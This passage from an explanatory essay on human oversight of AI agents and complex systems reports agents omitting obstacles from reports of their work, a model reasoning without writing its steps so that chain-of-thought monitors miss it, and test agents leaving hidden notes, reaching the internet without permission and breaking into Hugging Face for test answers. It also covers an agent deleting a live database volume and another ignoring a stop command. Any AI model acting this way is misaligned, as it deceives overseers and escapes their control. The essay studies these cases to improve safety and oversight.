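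Woods also lists a study in which an AI system's explanations did not improve how well people and the AI performed together. The AI's help could be useful or harmful, depending on how hard the problem was. This is only one result, and Woods gives no figures, but it counts against the assumption that explanations automatically make an agent easier to supervise.

### What an agent reports about itself

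The easiest way to find out what an AI agent did is to ask it. It can answer in plain English within seconds, and it can often reread the commands it issued. But a model writes an explanation the way it writes everything else, by producing text that fits what came before. It has no stored record of the computation that led to each action, so its account of its reasons is a reconstruction. The account may be right, but its fluency is not evidence of that. The PocketOS agent's "confession" has the same problem.

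A model can answer correctly but give a wrong account of how it found the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer, while another computed that the last digit had to be 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one.

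Agents can also misreport their own actions. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model the following month. One reason was that the model sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had and had not done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting.

The problem persisted in a milder form in the models that OpenAI released in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on the models' safety documents, quotes OpenAI describing both as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

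Suppose someone asks an agent to add up a year's sales from twelve monthly files. The agent cannot find the August file, so it adds up the other eleven and reports a total. Every number it used is correct, and nothing in the report would make a reader suspicious. Like the autopilot with the icy wing, the agent has worked around a problem so smoothly that the person in charge never learns of it. If another agent then uses the total to plan next year's stock, the missing month becomes even harder to trace.

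The two tests compare models with each other, so they do not show how often agents leave things out in ordinary use. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its programming tool, substantially reduced the omissions. A model can evidently behave better in general while its reports become less complete, which matters a good deal if people rely on those reports to judge its behaviour.

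People can use the log to catch a false statement about what the agent did, because it records the failed attempt to open the August file. They need a different check for whether the agent gave its real reason for carrying on, since the log cannot settle that. An agent's report is therefore useful for deciding where to look in the log, but it is a poor substitute for reading the log itself.

### What interpretability and logging can add

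Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is computing from its internal numbers, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the sum. It is the only approach here that directly addresses the model's opacity, and it can show that a fluent explanation is false. But in 2025 their method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a short one could take a person hours to understand. Methods have advanced since, but people also need the explanation before the action is over, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

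If somebody could have read that agent's internal state completely and instantly, they might have learned that it was treating the volume as part of the staging area, and stopped it. They still would not have learned from the model that Railway kept the backups on the same volume, because that was a fact about Railway. Interpretability could help people predict how an agent will behave, but not what its actions will do to everything around it.

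Many companies currently depend on the more readable text that a model writes while it works through a problem, called its chain of thought. This text comes before the action, so it is better evidence than an explanation afterwards, and a monitoring program can scan it for signs of trouble. But a model doesn't have to write down everything that affects its choice. Transformer reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematical problems without writing any steps, including some that would take a human expert about half an hour. The model could also reason in writing about one thing while answering a question about another. OpenAI concedes that this control over its written reasoning "reduces the trustworthiness" of the chain of thought as a way of detecting misbehaviour.

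OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation using more than 54,000 programming tasks from inside the company, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The most likely explanation is that the newer model behaves better. But if it is also better at controlling what it writes, some of the difference could come from misbehaviour the monitor missed. According to thezvi, monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, at least for now.

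Better logging could help sooner. Mumaw (2024) argues in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* that many accidents blamed on automation come from what it failed to show the crew. Mumaw says a crew should be able to see the automation's present state and targets, whether it can reach those targets, whether it is close to a limit, whether its data are valid, whether its plan makes sense in the circumstances, and how to intervene.

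A typical agent's log covers only part of this list: the commands the agent sent and the replies it received. For the PocketOS agent, a display of the kind Mumaw describes would have shown that it was about to delete a volume, that the volume held live data, and that nobody had confirmed the agent's guess about staging. Most of this information was available, but it would have had to come from Railway as well as the agent, and somebody would have had to delay the deletion long enough for a person to read it.

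Logs have other weaknesses. If many agents share one login, the log may not show which agent did what. It may also show that a command was sent but not what effect it had, a flaw shared by the valve lamp at Three Mile Island. Each company keeps its own logs, so when a disturbance spreads from one company to another, each has only part of the record. And a log helps only if the person reading it understands it.

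### OpenAI's test agents, 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents when the agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test answers. Hugging Face said they took "tens of thousands of automated actions" (quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, 2026). OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives dates that show how much various people could see at each stage.

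| Date | What happened | Who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents start leaving each other notes in a shared software service | Nobody is known to have noticed |
| 26 May | Agents are using the notes, and some have reached the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI sees some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | Responders trace it to a test and find the notes, but advise that the test need not stop |
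| 4–5 July | Heavy use by the agents knocks out the shared service | Responders find signs of a break-in and take the service offline |
| 8 July | A day after tests resume, agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again | OpenAI does not notice for another 11 days |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, which announces an intrusion on 16 July |
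| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and links it to the intrusion | Both companies |

It took 55 days from the first sighting to understand fully what had happened. The model's opacity caused very little of that delay. Agents had left requests in ordinary English, so people could see that agents were talking to each other without knowing why a network had produced the requests. The alert on 27 June also worked and led responders to the right test.

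No one had all the information. One team had seen the notes and the unauthorised internet access in May, and the responders in June also knew about the notes. Yet in early July, when OpenAI was deciding what to fix after the outage, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or what it meant. They treated the outage as a security fault in one service, closed the routes they had found, and let testing start again two days later. Hugging Face then had evidence of an intrusion but did not know that it came from a test at OpenAI, which was itself unaware of the intrusion.

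Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, "with the benefit of hindsight". That qualification is partly fair, because a timeline written afterwards includes the alerts that turned out to matter and omits whatever else the same people were dealing with. Woods and Sarter observed that reviewers of "going sour" accidents typically find that all the necessary data were there, and ask why nobody put them together. But the responders in June had more than a vague signal. They had found agents using a shared service in a way nobody intended, and decided that the test could go on.

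OpenAI's remedies include more monitoring of chains of thought and a more centralised process for handling incidents. The centralised process seems to address the failure more directly, because one group could then see the notes, the alert and the outage together. Monitoring could also have helped. OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products, which were not running in these tests, would have flagged the activity as unsafe.

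A later case suggests that OpenAI became much quicker at noticing incidents. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to be working offline reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes. OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours after the alert.

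## Whether a human supervisor can catch the failure in time

An alert is useful only if somebody can act on it. Companies that use AI agents often say that a person stays in charge and will step in if something goes wrong. That promise depends on five conditions, which also apply to a lifeguard at a busy pool:

- The lifeguard notices that a swimmer has gone under.
- They understand that the swimmer is drowning, not playing.
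- They have the means to help, such as a float.
- They reach the swimmer in time.
- They have the capacity to help, because they aren't already rescuing someone else.

The rescue fails if any of the five conditions is missing. If each held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five would hold about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). In practice they tend to fail together, because a lifeguard with four swimmers in trouble has less attention and time for each.

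Supervisors failed to stop the accidents described so far in time for different reasons. At Three Mile Island they mainly lacked an understanding of what was happening, and at PocketOS they mainly lacked time. Knight's staff also lacked a procedure for disconnecting SMARS.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation can make a supervisor's job harder. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People are bad at watching, and operators who seldom run a plant by hand get worse at running it, yet they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training.

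Research on how well people keep watch goes back to the 1940s, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed signals. Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer step around a blank dial and reporting its occasional double steps. They missed about 15 per cent of these in the first half hour and roughly a quarter after that.

Trust also makes a supervisor less likely to catch a failure. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers caught far fewer of its failures when it had been consistently reliable than when its reliability kept changing. When they had nothing to do except monitor the engines, they missed very few. A supervisor is therefore most likely to miss a failure when the system rarely fails and the supervisor has other work to do, as is the case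 for most people who use AI agents.

### Approving an agent's requests

Many coding agents ask the user to approve a command before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Careful review could produce a rate this high, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of commands if one in a thousand were dangerous.

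In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 people to do programming work and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 13.6 per cent of the participants refused it. About 17 per cent refused it early in a session, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

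The testers had nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic was also arguing for its product auto mode, an automated check that replaces most of the requests. But the result fits the older research on vigilance, and supervisors who caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did would still approve most of them.

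The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers blocked only six that it had let through, so the two together would have blocked 943. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts on his blog that asking people to approve every few steps does not produce safe behaviour. He also points out that the check missed 11 per cent. He prefers to run agents where they cannot reach anything that would do harm.

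Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

People did better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed each action separately blocked roughly 60 per cent of those.

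The two studies differ in ways that relate to Mackworth's work on vigilance. Yan's participants answered 18 requests, more than a third of them bad, and the prompts described each action. Anthropic's testers met one bad request among dozens of routine ones while trying to get other work done. Real use of coding agents is much closer to the conditions in Anthropic's study.

Yan also tested whether people do better when they set rules in advance. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as deleting something. They blocked a smaller share of excessive actions, by about 20 percentage points, than the group that decided on each action individually. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and they then approved most of what the agent asked to do. People in this group approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went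 ahead.

### Understanding what the agent wants to do

Even an attentive supervisor can miss a failure if the approval request is unclear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

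A supervisor who carefully reads the code an agent writes can still miss a failure, because an action such as deleting a file may leave no trace in the code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67 per cent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant.

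Knowing about the danger did not make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users may both hear of more problems and approve more. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported approving actions less carefully than others did, for six of the seven kinds of action in the survey.

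In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. These findings rely on self-reports from volunteers who do not represent all developers. The researchers warn that repeated approval may be a sign of fatigue, so an agent should not treat it as a lasting preference.

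### A million lines under one engineer

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69 per cent of developers agreed that reading line by line cannot keep up with the code agents write. In May 2026 the engineer Jarred Sumner used Claude agents to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he supervised up to 64 agents at a time. They translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, too fast for anyone to check their work line by line.

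At their peak the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and the finished change added just over a million lines. Someone who checked ten lines a minute, eight hours a day, would need about 210 working days to read it all. Sumner read a good deal of the code himself, comparing the two versions side by side, but other things did most of the checking:

- Each agent that wrote code had at least two others reviewing it. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong.
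- The Rust compiler rejected code that broke the language's rules. At one point it listed about 16,000 errors, which the agents then worked through.
- Bun's existing tests, which made more than a million checks on a single platform, ran against the new version. Sumner confirmed that the tests were actually running.

Sumner mostly watched for patterns. About two minutes into the main run, agents working in the same folder started undoing one another's work, and he had the instructions changed to forbid the commands responsible. Later, when functions would not compile, the agents replaced them with empty placeholders. He changed the reviewers' instructions, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

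The new version had 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and no longer did), all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary line of code was inside a check that Rust removes from finished programs, so the program worked in testing but not after release.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, but the code and the regressions are public. The case is good evidence that one person can supervise a very large job without reading most of it, but this job was unusually easy to check because the old program showed the right answer and a large set of tests already existed. The agents also worked on a copy, so Sumner could have discarded all their work. A company whose agents answer customers or move money has no such reference program and cannot always undo their actions.

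### Means and time

Some supervisors see and understand the problem but cannot stop it. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her real inbox and kept going when she told it to stop. A model may not follow instructions, so a dependable stop has to work from outside the model, for example by cutting off its access to the mailbox.

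How much time a supervisor has to act depends largely on the form of supervision. If the agent has to wait for approval, the supervisor can take as long as they like, but if it keeps working while someone watches, all three delays in the damage formula apply. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over from an automatic system in an emergency has no time to do this.

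Requiring approval therefore gives the supervisor more time to catch a failure than monitoring does, but it also takes more attention. Users of Claude Code shift from approval to monitoring as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people who have completed about 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

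Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent. That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence about safety. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical information or a correction, followed by the agent being slow or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90 per cent of steps run without interrupting.

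### The San Francisco blackout, 20 December 2025

A person supervising only one agent can give it their full attention. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has a pool of remote staff who help its cars in ambiguous situations. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across the city.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that the choice is safe. Waymo introduced these checks in its early days out of caution, and they worked during smaller outages. In this larger outage, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and the requests came in what the company calls a "concentrated spike". This created a backlog, and cars waited in the road for an answer.

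A resident quoted by Fortune (2025) saw five Waymo cars crowding the junction outside his apartment, and his driver had to swerve between them to pick him up. Waymo eventually suspended the service and had its cars pull over, then brought them back to its depots in groups.

City supervisors held a hearing on 2 March 2026. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, counts more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of the hearing. The figures may well have the same origin, but a car can stop more than once, so there could be fewer cars than stops.

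SFCTA also records that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and that police or fire crews moved at least two themselves. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation that had caused the blackout. Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was also slow to answer, which delayed people trying to report the problem.

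The cars were mostly able to cross a dark junction, and a member of staff could presumably have judged any one request, but there were more requests than the staff could handle.

### How a queue outgrows its staff

Suppose 70 people each take one minute to answer a request, so they clear 70 a minute. On a normal day the cars send 50 requests a minute and nobody waits long. A blackout raises the rate to 100 requests a minute. The backlog then grows by 30 a minute, and after 20 minutes 600 cars are waiting. A car that joins the queue at that point waits more than eight minutes (600 ÷ 70), although each answer still takes one minute.

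If requests then fall back to 50 a minute, the staff gain 20 a minute and clear the backlog in half an hour. But that assumes waiting cars cause no further trouble. In San Francisco some robotaxis blocked others. Suppose that, each minute, every 20 waiting cars trap one more car, which also asks for help:

| Minutes since the blackout | Cars waiting, if none block others | Cars waiting, if they block others |
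|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 377 |
| 20 (requests fall back to normal) | 600 | 992 |
| 30 | 400 | 1,364 |
| 40 | 200 | 1,971 |

In the right-hand column, the backlog keeps growing after the blackout's extra requests have stopped. This is the same kind of loop that kept Amazon's leases from recovering. The tipping point is a backlog of 400 cars, at which newly trapped cars use up exactly the 20 answers a minute that the staff have to spare. If the surge had ended after ten minutes, the backlog would have been 377 cars and would have slowly cleared.

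All these numbers are invented. At the hearing, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, so nobody outside the company can do the calculation properly. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests that poor handling of the queue may have made the delays grow beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause, though he calls this speculation. He says that clearing a jam may require helping particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car's request separately. He also raises a worse possibility, that a blackout could take down the wireless network and leave the cars with no remote help.

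More staff would raise the limit, but a company would have to pay for people who are idle on almost all other days. Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests instead. It can now tell the whole fleet that an area has lost power, so that cars cross dark junctions without sending a request. That should shorten the queue in the next blackout, but it also removes a human check that Waymo once wanted in those conditions.

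In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should require a company that mishandles a blackout to prove it can handle an earthquake.

### Supervision that works

Most of the evidence against human supervision shows only that it works badly when people are asked for approval too often. Users of Claude Code reject 3 per cent of permission requests but 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Some of the difference must come from disagreements about design unrelated to safety. But plans come up less often and describe the whole task, so users have a reason to read them and enough information to judge them.

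Developers want roughly this kind of interruption. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57 per cent when its instructions were ambiguous. Developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were also less likely to approve four types of action without checking, including destructive commands. The comparison gives them something concrete to check, but the survey cannot show that it made them careful.

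An agent would make far fewer requests if it asked for approval only before actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic's usage study classified about a million actions by agents built on its models and judged 0.8 per cent of them irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 250 actions would interrupt its user about twice. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, even with auto mode on.

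It is hard to recognise which two actions matter. The PocketOS agent guessed that its deletion would affect only the staging environment, so it might not have asked before deleting. An agent's own questions are still useful. On the hardest tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupt it. But the study does not show that it stops at the right moments, so the rule for irreversible actions should not depend on the agent's judgement alone.

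### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for the systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate for the system, supervisors must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and spot when it behaves abnormally
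- interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 covers noticing a failure, understanding it and having the means to act, but it sets no limit on how long an intervention may take or how many systems one person may supervise. A regulator could read both limits into the word "effectively", since a supervisor with 600 requests waiting can hardly oversee them effectively. The article's provision on over-reliance looks weaker, because the developers who knew most about agents' failures were no more careful than others when approving agents' actions.

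These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, Article 14 will not directly apply to driverless cars, which come under separate EU vehicle rules, or to most coding agents, which the Act does not class as high-risk.

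## Whether such accidents are inevitable

The AI Act's rules on oversight assume that careful design and attentive people can prevent most serious accidents. Perrow thought that for some systems they could not. His argument has four premises:

1. In a complex enough system, nobody can foresee every way the parts might affect one another.
2. Tight coupling lets an unforeseen interaction spread before anyone can stop it.
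3. If the system runs for long enough, such an interaction will eventually occur.
4. Extra safeguards make the system more complex, which creates new interactions.

Perrow concluded that designers cannot eliminate serious accidents from complex, tightly coupled systems. If a system could kill hundreds of people in a single accident, he recommended abandoning it, sharply scaling it back, or redesigning it to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

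Much of the criticism comes from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She agrees with Perrow that complexity and tight coupling are dangerous, but not that they make accidents inevitable.

### Guarding against causes nobody foresaw

Ships carry lifeboats although nobody can list every way a ship might sink. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, use this example to argue that engineers can limit harm without foreseeing its causes. Engineers can often prevent harm in the same way, by ruling out a dangerous state however it arises. A gas cooker that cuts off the gas when the flame goes out prevents a leak whether the cause was a draught or a pan boiling over. STPA, Leveson's hazard analysis method, builds on limits of this kind.

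Three Mile Island gives some support to both sides. The containment building held, although nobody had predicted the events inside it. But the operators were also enforcing a limit when they kept the pressurizer from filling up, and because their gauge was misleading, this deprived the core of water.

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) describes the crash of the Mars Polar Lander, which had a similar cause. The lander's software was supposed to shut down the engines on landing. When the legs unfolded during the descent, they gave off stray signals, as engineers would expect. The software treated these signals as a landing and stopped the engines too early. Every part had done what its specification required. Leveson and colleagues use the case to show that an accident can happen without broken parts, whereas Perrow's definition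 starts from failures. The case also shows that a sensible rule can cause a crash if something else produces the signal it relies on.

Leveson's reply therefore works best where a dangerous state is easy to recognise. "Never delete a live database" is a good rule for an AI agent, but applying it requires identifying which databases are live, and the PocketOS agent guessed wrong. A 48-hour delay on every deletion would have worked without that information.

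Leveson's optimism does not extend to every system. In a 2020 paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, she argues that nuclear command systems should be developed using only the most rigorous practices, which means that "unassurable technologies like AI are prohibited". Where engineers cannot show that a limit will hold, she gives much the same advice as Perrow.

### Coupling as a design choice

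Engineers can't stop nuclear fuel from giving off heat after a shutdown, but the plant's design affects how long the core can go without water. Leveson and colleagues argue that Perrow confused the natural process with the machinery that people build around it. Their main example is air traffic control, which keeps aircraft well apart, divides the sky into sectors and restricts how aircraft pass between them.

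They also object that Perrow gave each industry a single position on his chart. He listed space missions as tightly coupled, for instance, although spacecraft designers favour conservative, loosely coupled designs. He knew the American nuclear industry best, and it had historically used one basic design, so he may have mistaken features of that design for features of nuclear power in general.

Perrow accepts much of this. He writes that almost all the systems that started out complex and tightly coupled have become simpler or looser, but he answers that looser designs cost money. Canada's reactors were reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient, and he saw competition pushing plant owners to run their equipment "hotter, faster, bigger". Leveson and colleagues also say that loosely coupled designs are often less efficient. The two sides therefore disagree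 more about whether owners will pay for looser designs than about whether engineers can build them.

Preventing accidents with AI agents sometimes requires giving up very little. Extending Railway's 48-hour deletion delay to programs would mainly have inconvenienced customers whose scripts relied on immediate deletion.

### What "inevitable" leaves out

An inevitable accident may still be a very long way off. If a plant has the same chance p of a serious accident every year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one in n years is

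1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at one in a thousand, this comes to about 5 per cent over 50 years and 63 per cent over 1,000 years. The plant will probably close before it has an accident. But if there are 400 such plants, one of them will have an accident about every two and a half years on average. An accident can therefore be inevitable across an industry even though any one plant is unlikely to have one before it closes.

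The formula also assumes that the yearly chance of an accident never falls. Suppose it starts at 1 per cent and engineers halve it every year. The chances then add up to less than 2 per cent (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), however long the plant runs. An accident becomes certain over time only if the yearly chance does not keep falling fast enough.

Leveson and colleagues compare Perrow's chart with accident records and find that the two match poorly. Perrow placed nuclear weapons and aircraft in the most dangerous corner, yet no nuclear weapon had gone off by accident in more than 60 years, and airliners rarely crash. He placed mining and manufacturing in safer parts of the chart, although mines have historically been very dangerous and many refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates.

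Perrow can answer that he was predicting system accidents, which he calls rare, and that mines mostly have ordinary component failures. This is fair, but it makes his theory harder to test. He also admitted in a footnote that he might have based some systems' positions on the chart partly on his rough idea of how often they had system accidents. To the extent that he did, those systems' accident records cannot confirm the chart.

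Perrow's better answer is that a good record may owe a lot to luck. After the gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed at least 4,000 people by his account, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None was, because other necessary conditions were missing, such as the wrong wind or a crowd nearby that had no warning. He didn't count Bhopal as a system accident, but the point about luck applies to system accidents too.

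### Safeguards that cause accidents

In 1966 a piece of zirconium broke off inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan and blocked the flow of coolant, and the core partly melted. Dulac and colleagues recount that engineers had installed the piece as an extra safety feature. Backup parts can also make people overconfident. Managers launched the Challenger space shuttle in cold weather partly because it had a second rubber seal in case the first failed, but both seals failed.

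Maas expects the same problem with AI. Automatic monitors and tripwires add parts that can fail unnoticed or react unexpectedly, and operators who trust these safeguards may take bigger risks.

But a safeguard that causes accidents can still be worth having if it prevents more than it causes. If an airline industry has ten crashes a year, and a new warning device prevents six and causes one, the total falls to five. Perrow's premise is true here, since the device created a new kind of accident, but his conclusion does not follow.

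Many safeguards make a system simpler. Leveson and colleagues argue that Perrow concentrated on redundancy (adding spare parts or extra checks), which they consider among the least effective and most costly ways to make a system safe. An engineer can replace a poisonous material with a harmless one, or give two cables different plugs so that nobody can swap them. Similarly, giving an AI agent an access token that cannot delete anything removes a possible interaction without adding a monitor that might fail.

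Aviation is the best evidence that safeguards can make a system safer overall. According to *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, 2017 was the first year since the start of the jet age without a death in a passenger jet crash, partly because investigators draw lessons from every accident. The two 737 MAX crashes in the following two years show that progress can reverse, but they did not undo decades of improvement.

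Aviation improved over decades, with independent investigators and aircraft designs that stayed in service for many years. Companies replace AI models much faster, which makes the comparison with AI agents less comforting. The PocketOS agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's flagship in April 2026, and Vaid was experimenting with Claude Opus 5.5 before the end of the year.

### Organisations that rarely fail

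In the 1980s a group of researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, looked for organisations that did dangerous work with few disasters and asked what these had in common. They studied US aircraft carriers and air traffic control, among others, and called them high-reliability organisations.

The blog post *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists their main findings, as summarised by political scientist Scott Sagan. Leaders put safety first, people train constantly and learn from near misses, and important jobs have backups. On an aircraft carrier, for example, at least three people control the setting of the gear that catches landing planes. The people closest to a problem also have the authority to act on it.

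This last feature answers a dilemma that Perrow thought nearly insoluble. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because events move quickly and only the people at the top see the whole system. If it is also complex, it needs local control too, because only the operators on the spot can make sense of a strange combination of small failures. The Berkeley researchers found that authority could move during a crisis, and that even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier could call off a landing.

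Leveson and colleagues reply that the sailor's authority works because the sailor can only call off a landing. This almost always makes things safer, since there is little other traffic around a carrier, so the sailor does not need to understand the whole situation. At a busy airport, the same decision can be dangerous. Pilots who broke off a landing there have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway.

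They also doubt that the findings apply widely. The organisations studied had stable technology that they understood almost completely, and safety was often their main purpose. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can postpone flying in bad weather, but a company with a deadline is under pressure to carry on. Studying only organisations with good records cannot show that their habits caused those records, because failed organisations may have had the same habits.

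Even the good safety records are questionable. Roberts counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have had a disaster tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues find it hard to think of any organisation that would fail this test, and note that landings on aircraft carriers have a relatively high accident rate. They add that carriers and air traffic control are loosely coupled and fairly simple by Perrow's own definitions, so their safety supports his theory.

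Companies that use AI agents can still copy some of these habits. For example, they could give agents something like the sailor's power to call off a landing on a carrier. In the Google DeepMind study, about a quarter of the agents objected to the fake proofs but had no way to stop them.

### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

Sagan's book *The limits of safety* (1993) compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons, a demanding test for both. The United States had strong reasons to prevent an accident, and its forces had the backups, discipline and trial-and-error learning that the Berkeley researchers recommended. Perrow's theory has trouble explaining why no accident had ever caused a nuclear detonation.

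Sagan searched for near-accidents and found a number that were previously unknown. In the abstract of a talk, *Limits of safety*, he gives three reasons why safety has severe limits in these organisations: extra safety devices often bring hidden common-cause failures, tight coupling makes one failure quickly lead to others, and people protect their own group's interests, which hinders learning from mistakes. The last reason adds to Perrow's original theory. For example, a commander who fears blame may describe a near-accident as proof that the safeguards worked, so nobody fixes the fault.

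Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better, and Perrow agrees. But near-accidents can support either side. Leveson and colleagues point out that readers may take Sagan's cases as evidence of extraordinary luck or of robust defences.

The clean record is only limited evidence about the risk of a detonation. Suppose there were 20 serious near-accidents, independent of one another. If each had a 10 per cent chance of ending in a detonation, the chance of avoiding any detonation was about 12 per cent. If each had a 1 per cent chance, the chance of avoiding any was about 82 per cent. The record is therefore some evidence against the higher risk, but it is quite consistent with the lower one, which would still be alarming for a nuclear weapon.

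### Four cases of military software

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks that both theories start looking too late. In *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), he argues that many military accidents begin years earlier, when the armed forces order software from a contractor. The usual process runs in fixed stages, from requirements to design to testing, and the people who will use the software often try it only near the end, when changes are expensive. He examines four cases:

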